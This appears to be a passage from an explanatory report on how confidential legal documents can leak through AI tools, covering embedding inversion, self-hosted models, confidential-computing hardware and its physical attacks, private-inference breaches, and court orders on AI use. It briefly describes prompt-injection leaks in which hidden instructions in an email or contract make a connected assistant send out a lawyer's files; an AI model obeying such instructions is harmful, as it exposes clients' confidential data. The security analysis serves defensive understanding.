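Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, used a language model to recover text from its embedding. The model proposed words, and they kept those that brought the embedding of the guessed text closer to the target. This took about 30 seconds per email and needed no separate training for each embedding model. They conclude that a firm whose embeddings leak should act as if the documents had leaked.

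*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that works even when the attacker does not know which model produced the stolen embeddings. Different models arrange meanings in similar patterns, so a program can learn to line up one model's pattern with another's, much as a person could match two unlabeled maps of the same country by the shape of the coast. The program then translates the stolen embeddings into those of a model that the attacker has. This requires a large collection of embeddings. In one test, 10,000 embeddings from one of the two models were too few for good results, but 50,000 worked almost as well as a million. A large law firm's index could easily hold 50,000.

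The figures of about 80% include any reconstruction that another AI model judged to reveal some information about the original, so a correct subject line could be enough. The 80% in Jha's test applies only to the best pairs of models. The program also learned from two sets of text drawn from the same public collection, which is probably easier than learning from a firm's private files and text from elsewhere.

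*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, November 2026) tested the 2023 method on a newer OpenAI model. The method exactly recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of instructions about health, perhaps because many health questions begin the same way. The paper did not measure how often the method recovered names or numbers, which would matter most for an offer price.

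Adding a little random noise to each embedding can make the original text harder to reconstruct. In the 2023 experiments, it cut the reconstruction quality score to 13% of its original value and made search only about 2% worse. But Zhang's method still worked with a similar amount of noise.

Fields uses this research to defend the distinction between open and closed tools. He argues that these attacks need either access to the model or a stolen database, and that a closed deployment leaves attackers with "nothing to work with". He accepts that someone could break in and steal the embeddings, but treats this as the ordinary risk of cloud storage. A closed deployment does make theft harder, but a connected assistant is the kind of tool that builds a large index of embeddings to steal, while a chatbot that reads one uploaded letter may never need one.

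Embedding inversion adds little risk when the documents are stored beside the index, since a thief who can copy both has no reason to reconstruct anything. It adds the most risk when an outside company holds only the embeddings, or when a firm deletes a document but not its embedding.

### The merger letter in setups A and D

Suppose the solicitor wants a summary of the letter. In setup A, she uploads it to a free chatbot on default settings, where OpenAI may train on it and authorized staff may read it for several purposes. Copilot's terms, in setup D, are better on both training and staff access. D would clearly be the safer choice if these were the only ways the letter could leak.

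If she does not want AI help with the letter, OpenAI never receives it in setup A. In setup D, Copilot can still retrieve it from her sent mail whenever a question seems related, and so can the Copilot of any colleague with access to a copy. An outsider who finds a new flaw like EchoLeak needs only her email address to exploit it.

Copilot can also leak more than a free chatbot with no connectors. The chatbot can still read hidden instructions, for example in a draft contract from the other side, but it can leak only what is in that conversation and its memory of earlier ones. Copilot can leak anything the solicitor has permission to open, which may include every deal she has worked on.

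Defenders of enterprise tools can rightly point out that consumer tools now have connectors too. ShadowLeak shows that connecting ChatGPT to a mailbox creates the same kind of risk. The risk therefore comes from the connection, whether the product is sold to consumers or enterprises. An enterprise assistant with access to the whole firm's files is exposed to leaks that a free chatbot without connectors avoids.

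An enterprise administrator can restrict the connections. Microsoft lists data loss prevention (DLP) rules that keep labeled files, labeled emails and external emails out of Copilot's answers, block prompts containing sensitive information, and stop Copilot from sending such prompts to a web search. If the firm also hides the merger folder from Copilot and corrects the folder's permissions, D protects the letter better than A. But someone has to switch on several of these measures, and most of the regulators' definitions count Copilot as closed whether or not anyone has.

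The firm has less control if the solicitor connects a personal chatbot account to her work mailbox. That account could access much of what Copilot can, and the data would be exposed to the same training and staff access as in setup A. An administrator can block such connections to the firm's mail system, but only if he or she knows to look for them.

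## Running a model on one's own server or in protected hardware

A zero-retention agreement limits what a provider may keep, but the provider still receives the merger letter in readable form, and the firm has to trust the provider to discard it. Two designs remove the provider's access by technical means. In setup F, the firm runs an open-weight model on its own server, so no AI provider receives the letter. With confidential computing, the firm sends the letter to a provider's machine, but the hardware is supposed to prevent everyone, including the machine's operator, from reading it.

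### The letter on the firm's own server

Suppose the firm installs Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models, on a server in its office. The solicitor uploads the letter from her laptop, the server produces the summary, and the text never leaves the building. No AI company can train on it or let its staff read it, and a court can't order a provider to preserve a copy it never had. The break-ins at hosting companies in 2026 would not have exposed it either.

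The firm now has to look after the copies itself. The chat program may save a history, the server may log requests for troubleshooting, and a nightly backup may copy both. If nobody sets a deletion date, the letter could remain in a backup for years, and an opponent in a lawsuit could demand it. The firm's IT administrators can probably read everything, including files from deals they have no part in.

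If the server has an internet connection, connectors are as risky here as in setup D. The software may also send its developer telemetry (information about usage and errors). A crash report could contain part of the text the program was processing when it failed.

The programs that load and run a model can send data out of the server, and so can any extra code that comes with the model, but the model's parameters can't because they are only numbers. The firm can guard against telemetry, software that secretly sends data, and many prompt injection attacks by blocking the server's outgoing connections. Its staff would then have to install updates by hand, and the model could not search the web.

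### Model servers open to the internet

By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. A firm that wants its lawyers to share a server has to change this setting, and without a firewall or password, the change can let anyone on the internet reach the server.

*Silent Brothers*, a joint study by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 publicly reachable Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning. Far fewer were open at any one time. The scans detected 36% of the servers only once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. More than half were on networks that include home internet providers, so many probably belonged to hobbyists.

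A stranger who finds such a server can use its model for free, but that alone doesn't reveal the merger letter, because the model did not learn from summarizing it. The danger is greater if the model can search files, because the stranger could then ask it for a summary of current deals. Over 48% of the servers advertised that their models could call tools, meaning other programs, and some had combinations of models that suggested those servers were being used to search documents. SentinelLABS inferred this risk from the servers' configurations and does not report any stolen documents.

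### DeepSeek's chatbot and DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek runs a chatbot and also publishes open-weight models. Someone who uses the chatbot sends the letter to DeepSeek, which left a database of chat histories open in January 2025. A firm that downloads one of the models gets a file of parameters, which it can run without sending DeepSeek anything. If the firm instead uses the model through a hosting company, the host receives the letter.

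A ban on "DeepSeek" therefore covers three arrangements, but DeepSeek receives the letter in only one of them. A firm that fine-tunes the model still has to consider the risk that DeepSeek tampered with it.

A literal ban on "open-source" tools, the Upper Tribunal's term for ChatGPT, would be a worse mistake. It would forbid running a model with Ollama, which is open source, even though the letter never leaves the building in that setup, and it would allow the free version of ChatGPT.

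### How protected hardware works

Cloud companies have long encrypted data on disks and on the network. But a model needs readable text to work on, and this text normally sits unprotected in the machine's memory (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*). The operating system and anyone with privileged access to the machine can read it there.

Confidential computing encrypts the memory too. The processor holds the key and decrypts data only inside a protected area called a trusted execution environment (TEE). *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open design for running language models this way. It explains that on current servers, the model runs in a confidential virtual machine, a software computer whose entire memory the processor encrypts, so an administrator who copies that memory gets only encrypted data. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), the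 chips that do most of the calculation, also have a protected mode, and data stays encrypted as it travels between the processor and the GPU.

Encrypted memory is not enough by itself, because the program inside could save every letter it receives. The solicitor's device therefore needs remote attestation, a signed proof of which software is running. In simplified form, the check works as follows:

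1. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software, m = H(software). Any change to the software changes m.
2. The protected machine creates a public key, pk, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and a matching secret key that never leaves the protected memory.
3. The hardware signs both values, σ = Sign(m, pk), with a key that the chip's maker certifies.
4. The solicitor's device checks that σ is genuine and that m is on a published list of approved software.
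5. If both checks succeed, the device encrypts the letter with pk and sends it. Every other computer along the way handles only the encrypted version.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac to handle alone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the user's device encrypts a request only for servers whose software fingerprint matches a release in a public log. Apple can't remove an entry from the log without detection. It also publishes the software within 90 days so that outside researchers can look for flaws.

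The servers have no remote login for Apple's staff, not even for emergencies, and no general-purpose logging. They delete each request after answering it. At every restart, they change the encryption keys for their disks without saving the old ones, so anything left on a disk becomes unreadable.

Apple also planned for an attacker who gains control of a single server. An outside company relays each request to hide the device's IP address, and a single-use credential replaces the user's identity. This prevents the attacker from steering a particular person's requests, such as those of a lawyer known to work on corporate takeovers, to that server. Each device also encrypts its request so that only a few servers can decrypt it, which limits the attacker to a small share of all requests.

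*OpenPcc* objects that Apple both runs this service and makes the chips used to verify it, so a user who doubts Apple has no independent party to rely on. The paper's text makes the same criticism of Google's equivalent, but its comparison table lists Google as separating the two roles.

Apple's newer version partly answers the objection. In June 2026 the company extended the service to Google's data centers, where it uses Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new Siri runs there on a 1.2-trillion-parameter model built on Google's Gemini technology. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, any component that could leak user data needs attestation from at least two independent vendors, so a key stolen from one vendor would not be enough to fake it. Apple also keeps a cryptographically verifiable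 record of the Google machines it uses, which allows new entries but no changes to old ones. It planned to phase in all the protections over the summer, so the earliest users did not have the full set.

Under the German data protection authorities' definition, Private Cloud Compute would probably count as open, because anyone who buys a recent iPhone can use it. New York's courts list Azure as private, yet Microsoft's staff have more access to flagged text there than Apple's staff have to Private Cloud Compute's inputs.

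### Protected hardware for other models

Google announced its own version, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's chips for Pixel phone features such as summaries of recordings. Yagnik (2025), in *Private AI Compute*, promises that nobody but the user can access the data, "not even Google". An outside auditor validated the initial design, according to TechInformed's *Google launches Private AI Compute for cloud Gemini with on-device-level privacy*. *OpenPcc* points out that Google publishes neither the code nor the finished programs, so other researchers can't check them as they can Apple's.

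In 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere added protected hardware to Model Vault, which gives each business customer a separate deployment of Cohere's models. Cohere says that every answer comes with an attestation report, but Kerner found it unclear whether the machine is verified for each request or only when it starts.

OpenAI previewed a similar service, Private Inference, in September 2026. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company began testing it with a small group of business customers on November 25. Anthropic has published a general design. Most firms therefore can't yet send the letter to either company's best models in this way, but they can rent protected machines from Google Cloud and run an open-weight model on them. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes free software from Google that encrypts each prompt for a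 machine that the customer's program has already checked.

This design could also limit what a court can get from a provider. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that nobody can use a subpoena to obtain queries that the provider can't read. That seems right for the provider's copy, as long as the product doesn't save a readable chat history elsewhere. The court could still order the firm to hand over its own copy.

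### Attacks with a cheap device and a screwdriver

In 2025, two groups of researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat this protection. Both attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

They exploit a shortcut in the encryption. Current server processors calculate

c = E_k(address, data),

where k is the secret key and c is the encrypted version that goes to memory. If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, c is the same both times. An attacker who records the traffic can't decrypt it directly, but he can recognize repeated values and match them to values he already knows.

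In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used this to steal the keys that sign attestations. They built their equipment for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. The attacker also has to modify the server's operating system. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) quotes a report that calls it a three-minute attack.

Stealing an attestation key is worse than reading one machine's memory, because the attacker can use the key to sign a false proof for an ordinary computer with no protection. The solicitor's device would accept the signature and fingerprint, then encrypt the letter in a form the attacker could read. Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running an AI program with no protection, by presenting a proof from a different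 computer.

The other attack, Battering RAM, uses a device that costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers developed it with colleagues in Birmingham. The device behaves normally while the server runs its startup checks, then redirects protected memory addresses to places the attacker controls. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, explains that this lets an attacker read memory protected by SGX, Intel's older system, and forge attestations on AMD's. The attack works only on machines with DDR4 memory, the generation before the DDR5 that TEE.fail targets.

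Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that its protection isn't meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. AMD takes the same view, and SC Media reports that neither company plans a fix. Intel has indicated that a software update can't change the way its current processors encrypt memory. An earlier Intel design for personal computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted such attacks. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that Intel discontinued this design, partly because it was slow, and describes waiting for a robust hardware fix as unrealistic.

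The chipmakers' position makes sense for a customer who trusts the guards at a data center but not the administrators who log in from elsewhere. It fits less well with the promise that even the provider can't read the data, since the provider may own the building. For the merger letter, the risk is probably small at a large company's guarded site and greater at a little-known hosting company. Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers accept proofs only from machines in places known to be secure. Apple's record of its machines could help customers do this.

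Protected hardware doesn't stop every attack. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used only software to extract the root attestation secret from AMD's Milan server processors.

### Protected services that leaked anyway

The known breaches of protected AI services in late 2026 had simpler causes. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that Phala, which sells only this kind of hosting, was apparently one of the three providers OpenRouter dropped after HD Moore ran tests with fake secrets planted in prompts. The breached Phala server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection.

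In May 2026, amiller's *Is private inference real yet?* had already found that all of Phala's own models ran on software that let the operator log in remotely. The hardware measured the startup script that set up this access, so the attestation could be genuine and still describe a machine with a back door.

At another provider, NEAR AI, an attacker ran malicious code inside the protected area between November 6 and 8. The hardware worked as designed, but the attacker got in through flaws in the approved software, including an administrative function for which NEAR had never set a password. An outside reviewer had pointed out the missing password in August but had not seen how an attacker could reach and exploit the function.

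A third flaw affected the encryption of the answers. Venice, which resells protected services, passed along the key for encrypting each answer in an unencrypted part of the message. Someone inside Venice could have substituted their own key and read the summary of the letter, even though the letter itself had been sent securely. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's, missed this flaw.

Attestation identifies the software, but a person still has to read it and judge whether it is safe. Few law firms could do that, so most depend on outside researchers, who can do it much better if the company publishes its code. A rule against open-source tools would therefore discourage companies from publishing code, which helps make protected hardware trustworthy.

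### Capability, money and staff

The strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are not available to download, so a firm with its own server has to choose among open-weight models. Its choice depends mostly on memory:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8.

| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits each | Memory at 4 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 28 GB | 7 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB |
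| 1.2 trillion | 2,400 GB | 600 GB |

Storing each parameter in fewer bits saves memory but usually loses some accuracy. Nvidia's H100, a common data center GPU, has 80 GB of memory, so a model as large as Siri's would need at least eight of them even at 4 bits per parameter. Most people who host their own models run much smaller ones. In SentinelLABS's scans, the most common models had 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of all versions, compressed or not, used 4 bits.

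Suppose a server that can run a very large model costs $300,000 and lasts four years. That is $75,000 a year before electricity and staff, or $150 per lawyer at a firm of 500 and $15,000 at a firm of five. The firm also needs someone to install updates, set passwords, control the logs and respond to a break-in. Nvidia has the chips and engineers for this, and Kerner cites reports that the company moved sensitive work to its own models after Anthropic changed its retention policy. A five-person firm would do better to run a small model on the solicitor's laptop, since summarizing one letter doesn't require the best model available. If the laptop runs the model through Ollama, the default setting blocks connections from other machines.

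Protected hardware sacrifices less speed and needs fewer staff than one's own server. In a test with a small model, *OpenPcc*'s own checks added less than 10% to the time the GPU needed for its calculations, not counting any slowdown from the hardware's protected mode. Cohere charges nothing extra for its protected version. OpenAI's service was still in alpha in late November and had no published price, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026).

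Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it, would remove the need to trust the hardware. But one such system that *OpenPcc* cites produces only about 0.2 tokens a second, so a 300-token summary of the letter would take about 25 minutes.

An iPhone does the customer's side of the attestation check automatically, but a firm that builds its own tool has to make sure the program refuses to send the letter when the check fails. A program that skips the check will send the letter anyway and return the same summary, so the solicitor can't tell from the summary that the check was skipped.

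## Rules that ask about safeguards instead of labels

A solicitor has to check an AI tool before she uploads a confidential letter to it. For this check, some newer rules focus more on whether the provider trains on inputs, how long it keeps them and who may read them than on what the provider calls the product.

### The Illinois guide

The Illinois ARDC's guide to AI for lawyers divides tools run by outside companies into four classes: public, consumer, business and enterprise. These are still labels, but a tool's safeguards determine its class, and the ARDC tells lawyers not to draw conclusions from its price or marketing. The classes differ in login, training and retention as follows.

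| Safeguard | Public | Consumer | Business | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login | None needed | Individual accounts, perhaps with only a password | A second proof of identity, such as a code | Central control of accounts, such as one company login |
| Training on inputs | The user has to accept it | The user can usually opt out | Off by default, with a contractual promise | Off by default, with a contractual promise |
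| Retention | The provider decides | The provider mostly decides | The customer decides | The customer decides |

Changing a tool's settings can move it toward a safer class. The guide therefore distinguishes setups A and B, the free chatbot with training on and with training off, while most regulators' definitions treat them alike. But the Illinois ARDC doesn't fully follow its own advice. In a footnote, it classes the free version of ChatGPT as public and the paid Plus and Pro plans as consumer tools. All three offer the same opt-out from training, so on that safeguard they belong in the same class.

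The guide then matches the classes to kinds of information. The Illinois ARDC presents these pairings as one lawyer's reasonable choices, not as a binding rule.

| Information | Public | Consumer | Business | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to any client | Allowed, with caution | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| About a client, but not identifiable | Informed consent | Notice and a right to opt out | Notice and a right to opt out | Allowed |
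| Confidential | Never | Informed consent, with protective settings on | Notice and a right to opt out | Notice and a right to opt out |
| Sensitive and personal, such as medical records | Never | Never | Written consent, unless the tool has every enterprise safeguard | Preferred; consent may still be wise |

The merger letter is confidential but contains no sensitive personal information, so the solicitor could use a business tool after giving her client notice. Under this distinction, a client's bank details would need more protection than an offer price that could move the stock market. She can correct for this by using the five factors that the Illinois ARDC takes from the state's professional rules. They are how sensitive the information is, how likely disclosure is without further safeguards, how much those safeguards cost, how hard they are to set up, and how much they would hinder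 her work.

The Illinois ARDC guide also defines zero data retention unusually. It describes the ideal as a provider that removes text from its servers immediately after the lawyer deletes it. Providers normally use the term to mean that they don't store the text at all after answering. A provider could meet the guide's definition and still keep the letter for a year if the solicitor forgot to delete it.

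### A court order about contract terms

In discovery, the two sides in an American lawsuit exchange documents, and a judge can issue a protective order that limits what the recipient does with them. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado had to decide how such an order should deal with AI. Archie Morgan, who had no lawyer, was suing his former employer for discrimination. The company wanted to restrict his use of AI on its confidential documents and to know which tool he had used.

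Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell rejected both sides' drafts and wrote her own clause. A party may put confidential material into an AI tool only if its contract with the provider meets these conditions:

1. The provider may not store or use inputs to train or improve its model.
2. The provider may not disclose inputs to a third party unless the service can't work otherwise, and any such third party must accept equally strict duties.
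3. The party can have all the confidential material deleted on request.

The party must also keep written documentation of these terms. Nothing in the clause depends on whether the product is public or enterprise.

Morgan's draft would have excluded any tool whose terms let the provider's staff review inputs. The judge found the draft too vague and thought it dealt mainly with intruders. But the clause she wrote has no such restriction, and a provider's employee is not obviously a third party, so the rejected draft was stricter about human review.

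Her third condition, a right to delete everything on request, may be harder to meet than it looks. Anthropic, for example, can keep a flagged business chat for two years. A court can also override the right, as happened to OpenAI's Team customers in 2025.

The judge acknowledged that her clause would exclude most, if not all, cheap mainstream tools, and that this "disadvantages pro se litigants", who represent themselves. Suitable accounts might be available only through an organization's purchasing department or at a price they are unlikely to pay. She warned both sides not to mark too many documents confidential and left Morgan free to use AI on everything else.

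He could also run a small open-weight model on his laptop without sending the documents to anyone. But the clause requires a contract with an AI provider, and he would have no provider to contract with. An order like this should exempt models that run entirely on the party's own machine.

The judge was less strict about Morgan's own notes, holding that his exchanges with a chatbot could be protected as work product even though public chatbots collect user data. She reasoned that a litigant normally loses that protection only by making it likely that an opponent will get the material. She distinguished *Heppner*, in which a criminal defendant had acted apart from his lawyers. A public chatbot can therefore be private enough for a litigant's own strategy even if it is unsuitable for the other side's secrets.

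### Bans on all tools and on open tools

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota issued a much simpler order in *Fiorito v. Metropolitan Council* (2025). It forbids both sides from disclosing confidential data to "any generative artificial intelligence platform", whatever the platform's contract says. Michael Fiorito, who also represented himself, did not object to the order's content. The order also lets him read the same data on a public library computer if he deletes it after each session. It is hard to see why a library computer should be acceptable when an AI service with a strict confidentiality contract is not.

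In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, a 2026 case in Kansas, people living near a chemical plant said its emissions had made them ill. *4 Emerging Approaches To AI Protective Order Language* (Bush, 2026) describes the original protective order, which covered only confidential documents. Under that order, a party had to give notice before using an AI tool and let the other side object. It could train a tool on the documents only if nobody used that tool for anything else, and it had to delete everything when the case ended.

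In March, Judge Angel Mitchell went further and barred the parties from putting any discovery material, confidential or not, into open tools, though they could still use closed ones. The residents complained about the cost, but she noted that they gave no figure. She also did not require the companies to support their security claims with an expert, according to eDiscovery Today's *Access to Open AI Tools for Reviewing Discovery Materials Denied by Court* (2026).

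Her main reason was that nobody can retrieve a document from a tool that learns from it. The residents never directly answered this point, though they could have replied that several consumer tools let users turn training off and that providers normally remove deleted chats within 30 days. She also assumed that an upload opens the data to "public consumption", the same error as in *Munir*.

Oddly, the residents may post a nonconfidential document on a website but may not upload it to ChatGPT. Boehning and Toal (2026), in *Court Extends Protective Order's AI Restrictions to All Discovery Materials*, quote the court's explanation that public tools could create a "centralized repository" on a new scale. Users can't search one another's uploads, which makes that danger less serious. The judge makes a better, practical argument that companies that fear such uploads may hand over fewer documents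 or black out more of them. This could happen even if their fears are exaggerated.

A later Kansas ruling concerned Alan Tillman, whom Airbnb was suing over a trademark. He had given OpenAI's Codex access to a folder on his computer that held Airbnb's confidential documents, and he argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files never left his drive. Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, reports that on December 2 Judge Jennifer Wieland rejected this argument and found that he had broken the protective order. The order required him to certify the tool's deletion, access and security safeguards in writing before giving it access. Her decision makes technical sense, since a model on OpenAI's servers can review a local file only if software sends it the text.

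Bloomberg Government's *Judges' Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* (2026) notes that neither *Morgan* nor *Jeffries* settled the penalties for breaking such orders, and that no binding precedent defines an acceptable closed tool.

### Whether a person may see the document

Fields proposes a single test for barristers, which is whether the provider reserves the right to let a human see the data for training, safety review or sharing with others. If it does, confidential documents should stay out. Fields believes that Copilot passes because its enterprise terms rule out retention, training and human review. He is wrong about retention, since Microsoft 365 Copilot keeps a chat history. But Microsoft's earlier documentation did exempt the product from human abuse review, so it passes on human review, his main concern.

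Other enterprise services do less well. Microsoft's Azure fails unless Microsoft has granted the customer an exemption. Google Workspace passes only as long as the customer does not permit review. Even OpenAI's API with zero data retention fails on a strict reading, because staff may examine an image that software has flagged as child sexual abuse material. If "sharing" includes legally required disclosures, hardly any provider passes.

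The question would be more useful if it also covered when a person may read the text and who that person is. Even as written, it can correct the public or enterprise label, since Apple's consumer service, Private Cloud Compute, passes, while Azure, an enterprise service, fails on its default terms.

### Which leaks the rules prevent

The table shows whether each rule would prevent a leak of the merger letter, assuming the solicitor uses AI whenever the rule allows. "Partly" means the rule makes the leak less likely or less serious. The human-access test is Fields's question.

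| Leak path | *Morgan* | *Fiorito* | *Jeffries* | Human-access test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider trains on the letter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The provider's staff read it | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| A court demands the provider's copy | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| A break-in or software fault exposes it | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| An observer studies the encrypted traffic | No | Yes | No | No |
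| Hidden instructions make a connected assistant send it out | No | Yes | No | No |
| A colleague gets it from the firm's own fine-tuned model | No | Unclear | Yes | No |

*Fiorito* does best because it allows almost no AI use, but the restriction only works if people follow it. The law firm Fredrikson points out that such a restriction can be expensive in cases with huge numbers of documents, where AI can help find the important ones and identify those that are privileged.

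*Morgan* and the human-access test both rely on contracts, which govern what a provider chooses to do but not software faults or break-ins. *Jeffries* handles fine-tuning better because its original order confined any tool trained on the documents to one case.

The table leaves out the Illinois guide because it covers several safeguards that lawyers should weigh together. Stronger logins make it harder to break into an account, and shorter retention leaves less data for a thief or a court to obtain. But an email like the one in EchoLeak can reach a lawyer with a company login as easily as it can reach anyone else. The ARDC expects that firms may be unable to switch off AI built into systems such as Microsoft 365, and recommends enterprise safeguards in that case. To protect against such an email, those safeguards would have to include correct file permissions and limits on outside email.

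The guide does say that if a legal product runs on another company's model, which a single contract can hide, the lawyer may have to research that company's safeguards too. That research could have alerted a firm whose supplier used one of the hosting companies that hackers stole from in 2026.

### The case for a simple label

Bush argues that the great advantage of a complete ban is that people can hardly break it without knowing. Nobody has to read a contract or understand how a model works to follow it. A rule against public tools is nearly as easy to follow, and it steers people without technical help away from free chatbots that train on their inputs by default.

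A more accurate rule can even produce worse results if people apply it badly. Suppose 10% of the tools that lawyers choose by label are unsafe, compared with 2% of those they choose by reading the terms carefully. If one lawyer in five skips the reading and picks at random from a market where half the tools are unsafe, the careful rule leads to an unsafe choice in

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 50% = 11.6%

of cases, slightly more than the label does.

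This argument supports a total ban or a list of named products better than it supports a rule based on the words "public" and "enterprise", which regulators define in different ways. A label can also make people less careful, because a firm that has paid for a closed tool may see no reason to check who can open its merger folder.

Cost is an objection to both the label and *Morgan*'s contract test. Rules could reduce the burden by accepting cheaper safeguards. The ARDC, for example, lets a lawyer put confidential information into a consumer tool if the lawyer uses protective settings and has the client's informed consent.

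Rules that name products also go out of date. V2X's draft clause mentioned Bard, which Google had already renamed Gemini. Sidley's *Generative AI in Discovery* recommends describing concrete safeguards instead, because they last longer. But providers change their safeguards too. When Anthropic began keeping some zero-retention customers' text in June 2026, any firm relying on written proof from May would have had to check it again.

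Some lawyers try to combine the two approaches by defining a label through safeguards. In sample wording from the law firm Nelson Mullins, a "Public Generative AI Platform" includes a commercially hosted tool whose provider may retain inputs, train on them or let staff review them. If retention alone is enough, ChatGPT Business counts as public. A Connecticut order says AI tools should not host confidential material on "public cloud servers", according to Mealey's *PFAS Protective Order Sets Protocol For Confidentiality, Use Of Generative AI* (2026). The computer industry calls Microsoft's Azure a public cloud, so a literal reader might also exclude Microsoft 365 Copilot.

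### Checking a provider's promises

A rule about safeguards is useful only if someone can check whether the safeguards exist. Many American bar authorities tell lawyers to "ensure" that an AI tool is secure. Needham (2025) argues in *Regulation of the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* that an ordinary lawyer cannot do this, because they can read the contract but cannot see whether the provider obeys it.

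The District of Columbia's bar, for example, suggests that lawyers ask whether the provider or other outsiders will see the information, and whether it could affect the tool's answers to later users in a way that reveals it. These are good questions, and the second covers memorization, but the lawyer has to take the provider's word for the answers. Kentucky's bar suggests that a written promise may be enough, but concedes that it may be impossible to tell whether the provider has kept it.

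Lawyers already trust cloud storage companies without inspecting their systems. Needham replies that a storage company has every reason to protect its customers' files, whereas an AI company can improve its product by training on them. She overstates the difference for business customers, since an AI company caught training on a law firm's files would lose customers too. Her argument is stronger if the company is unlikely to be caught, and a customer would rarely notice that a later model had trained on its letters.

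Even an honest provider's promise is worth checking, because the provider can break it without realizing it, as the hosting companies that hackers robbed in 2026 did. Outsiders can test some promises without access to a provider's secrets, as Dragos did with its planted login keys. But most such tests can only reveal failures, and few law firms could plant two million prompts.

Needham therefore wants the bodies that regulate lawyers to hire technical experts, audit AI providers, and keep a list of approved companies, removing any that break their contracts. States could share the results. She compares this to the rules on client money, which lawyers may keep only in approved banks. She acknowledges that legal regulators can rely on bank regulators for most of the vetting of banks, and that no comparable system exists for AI companies in the United States. Until there is one, she wants regulators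 to specify which checks are enough for lawyers to meet their duty.

Providers often offer an audit report as evidence. In a SOC 2 report, a common kind in the United States, an accountant examines a company's controls, such as who can open customer data. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over several months. Every SOC 2 report covers security, but confidentiality and privacy are optional, so a lawyer has to check the scope. Certification under ISO 27001, an international standard, shows that a company has a system for managing security risks, but not that the company never trains on inputs.

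Auditors usually examine samples. If 1% of the times staff opened customers' text were improper, an auditor who checked 25 of them at random would have about a 22% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵) of finding at least one improper case. A clean report is good evidence that a company takes security seriously, but auditors don't normally test whether a model has memorized a letter or whether a hidden instruction can get past an email filter. Expert reviewers can also miss flaws, as they did in Venice's encryption.

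Needham's list of approved companies would itself be a label, and the solicitor could not tell from a company's name alone whether she could upload the merger letter. Each entry would also need to include the product, the plan, the required settings and the date of the last check.
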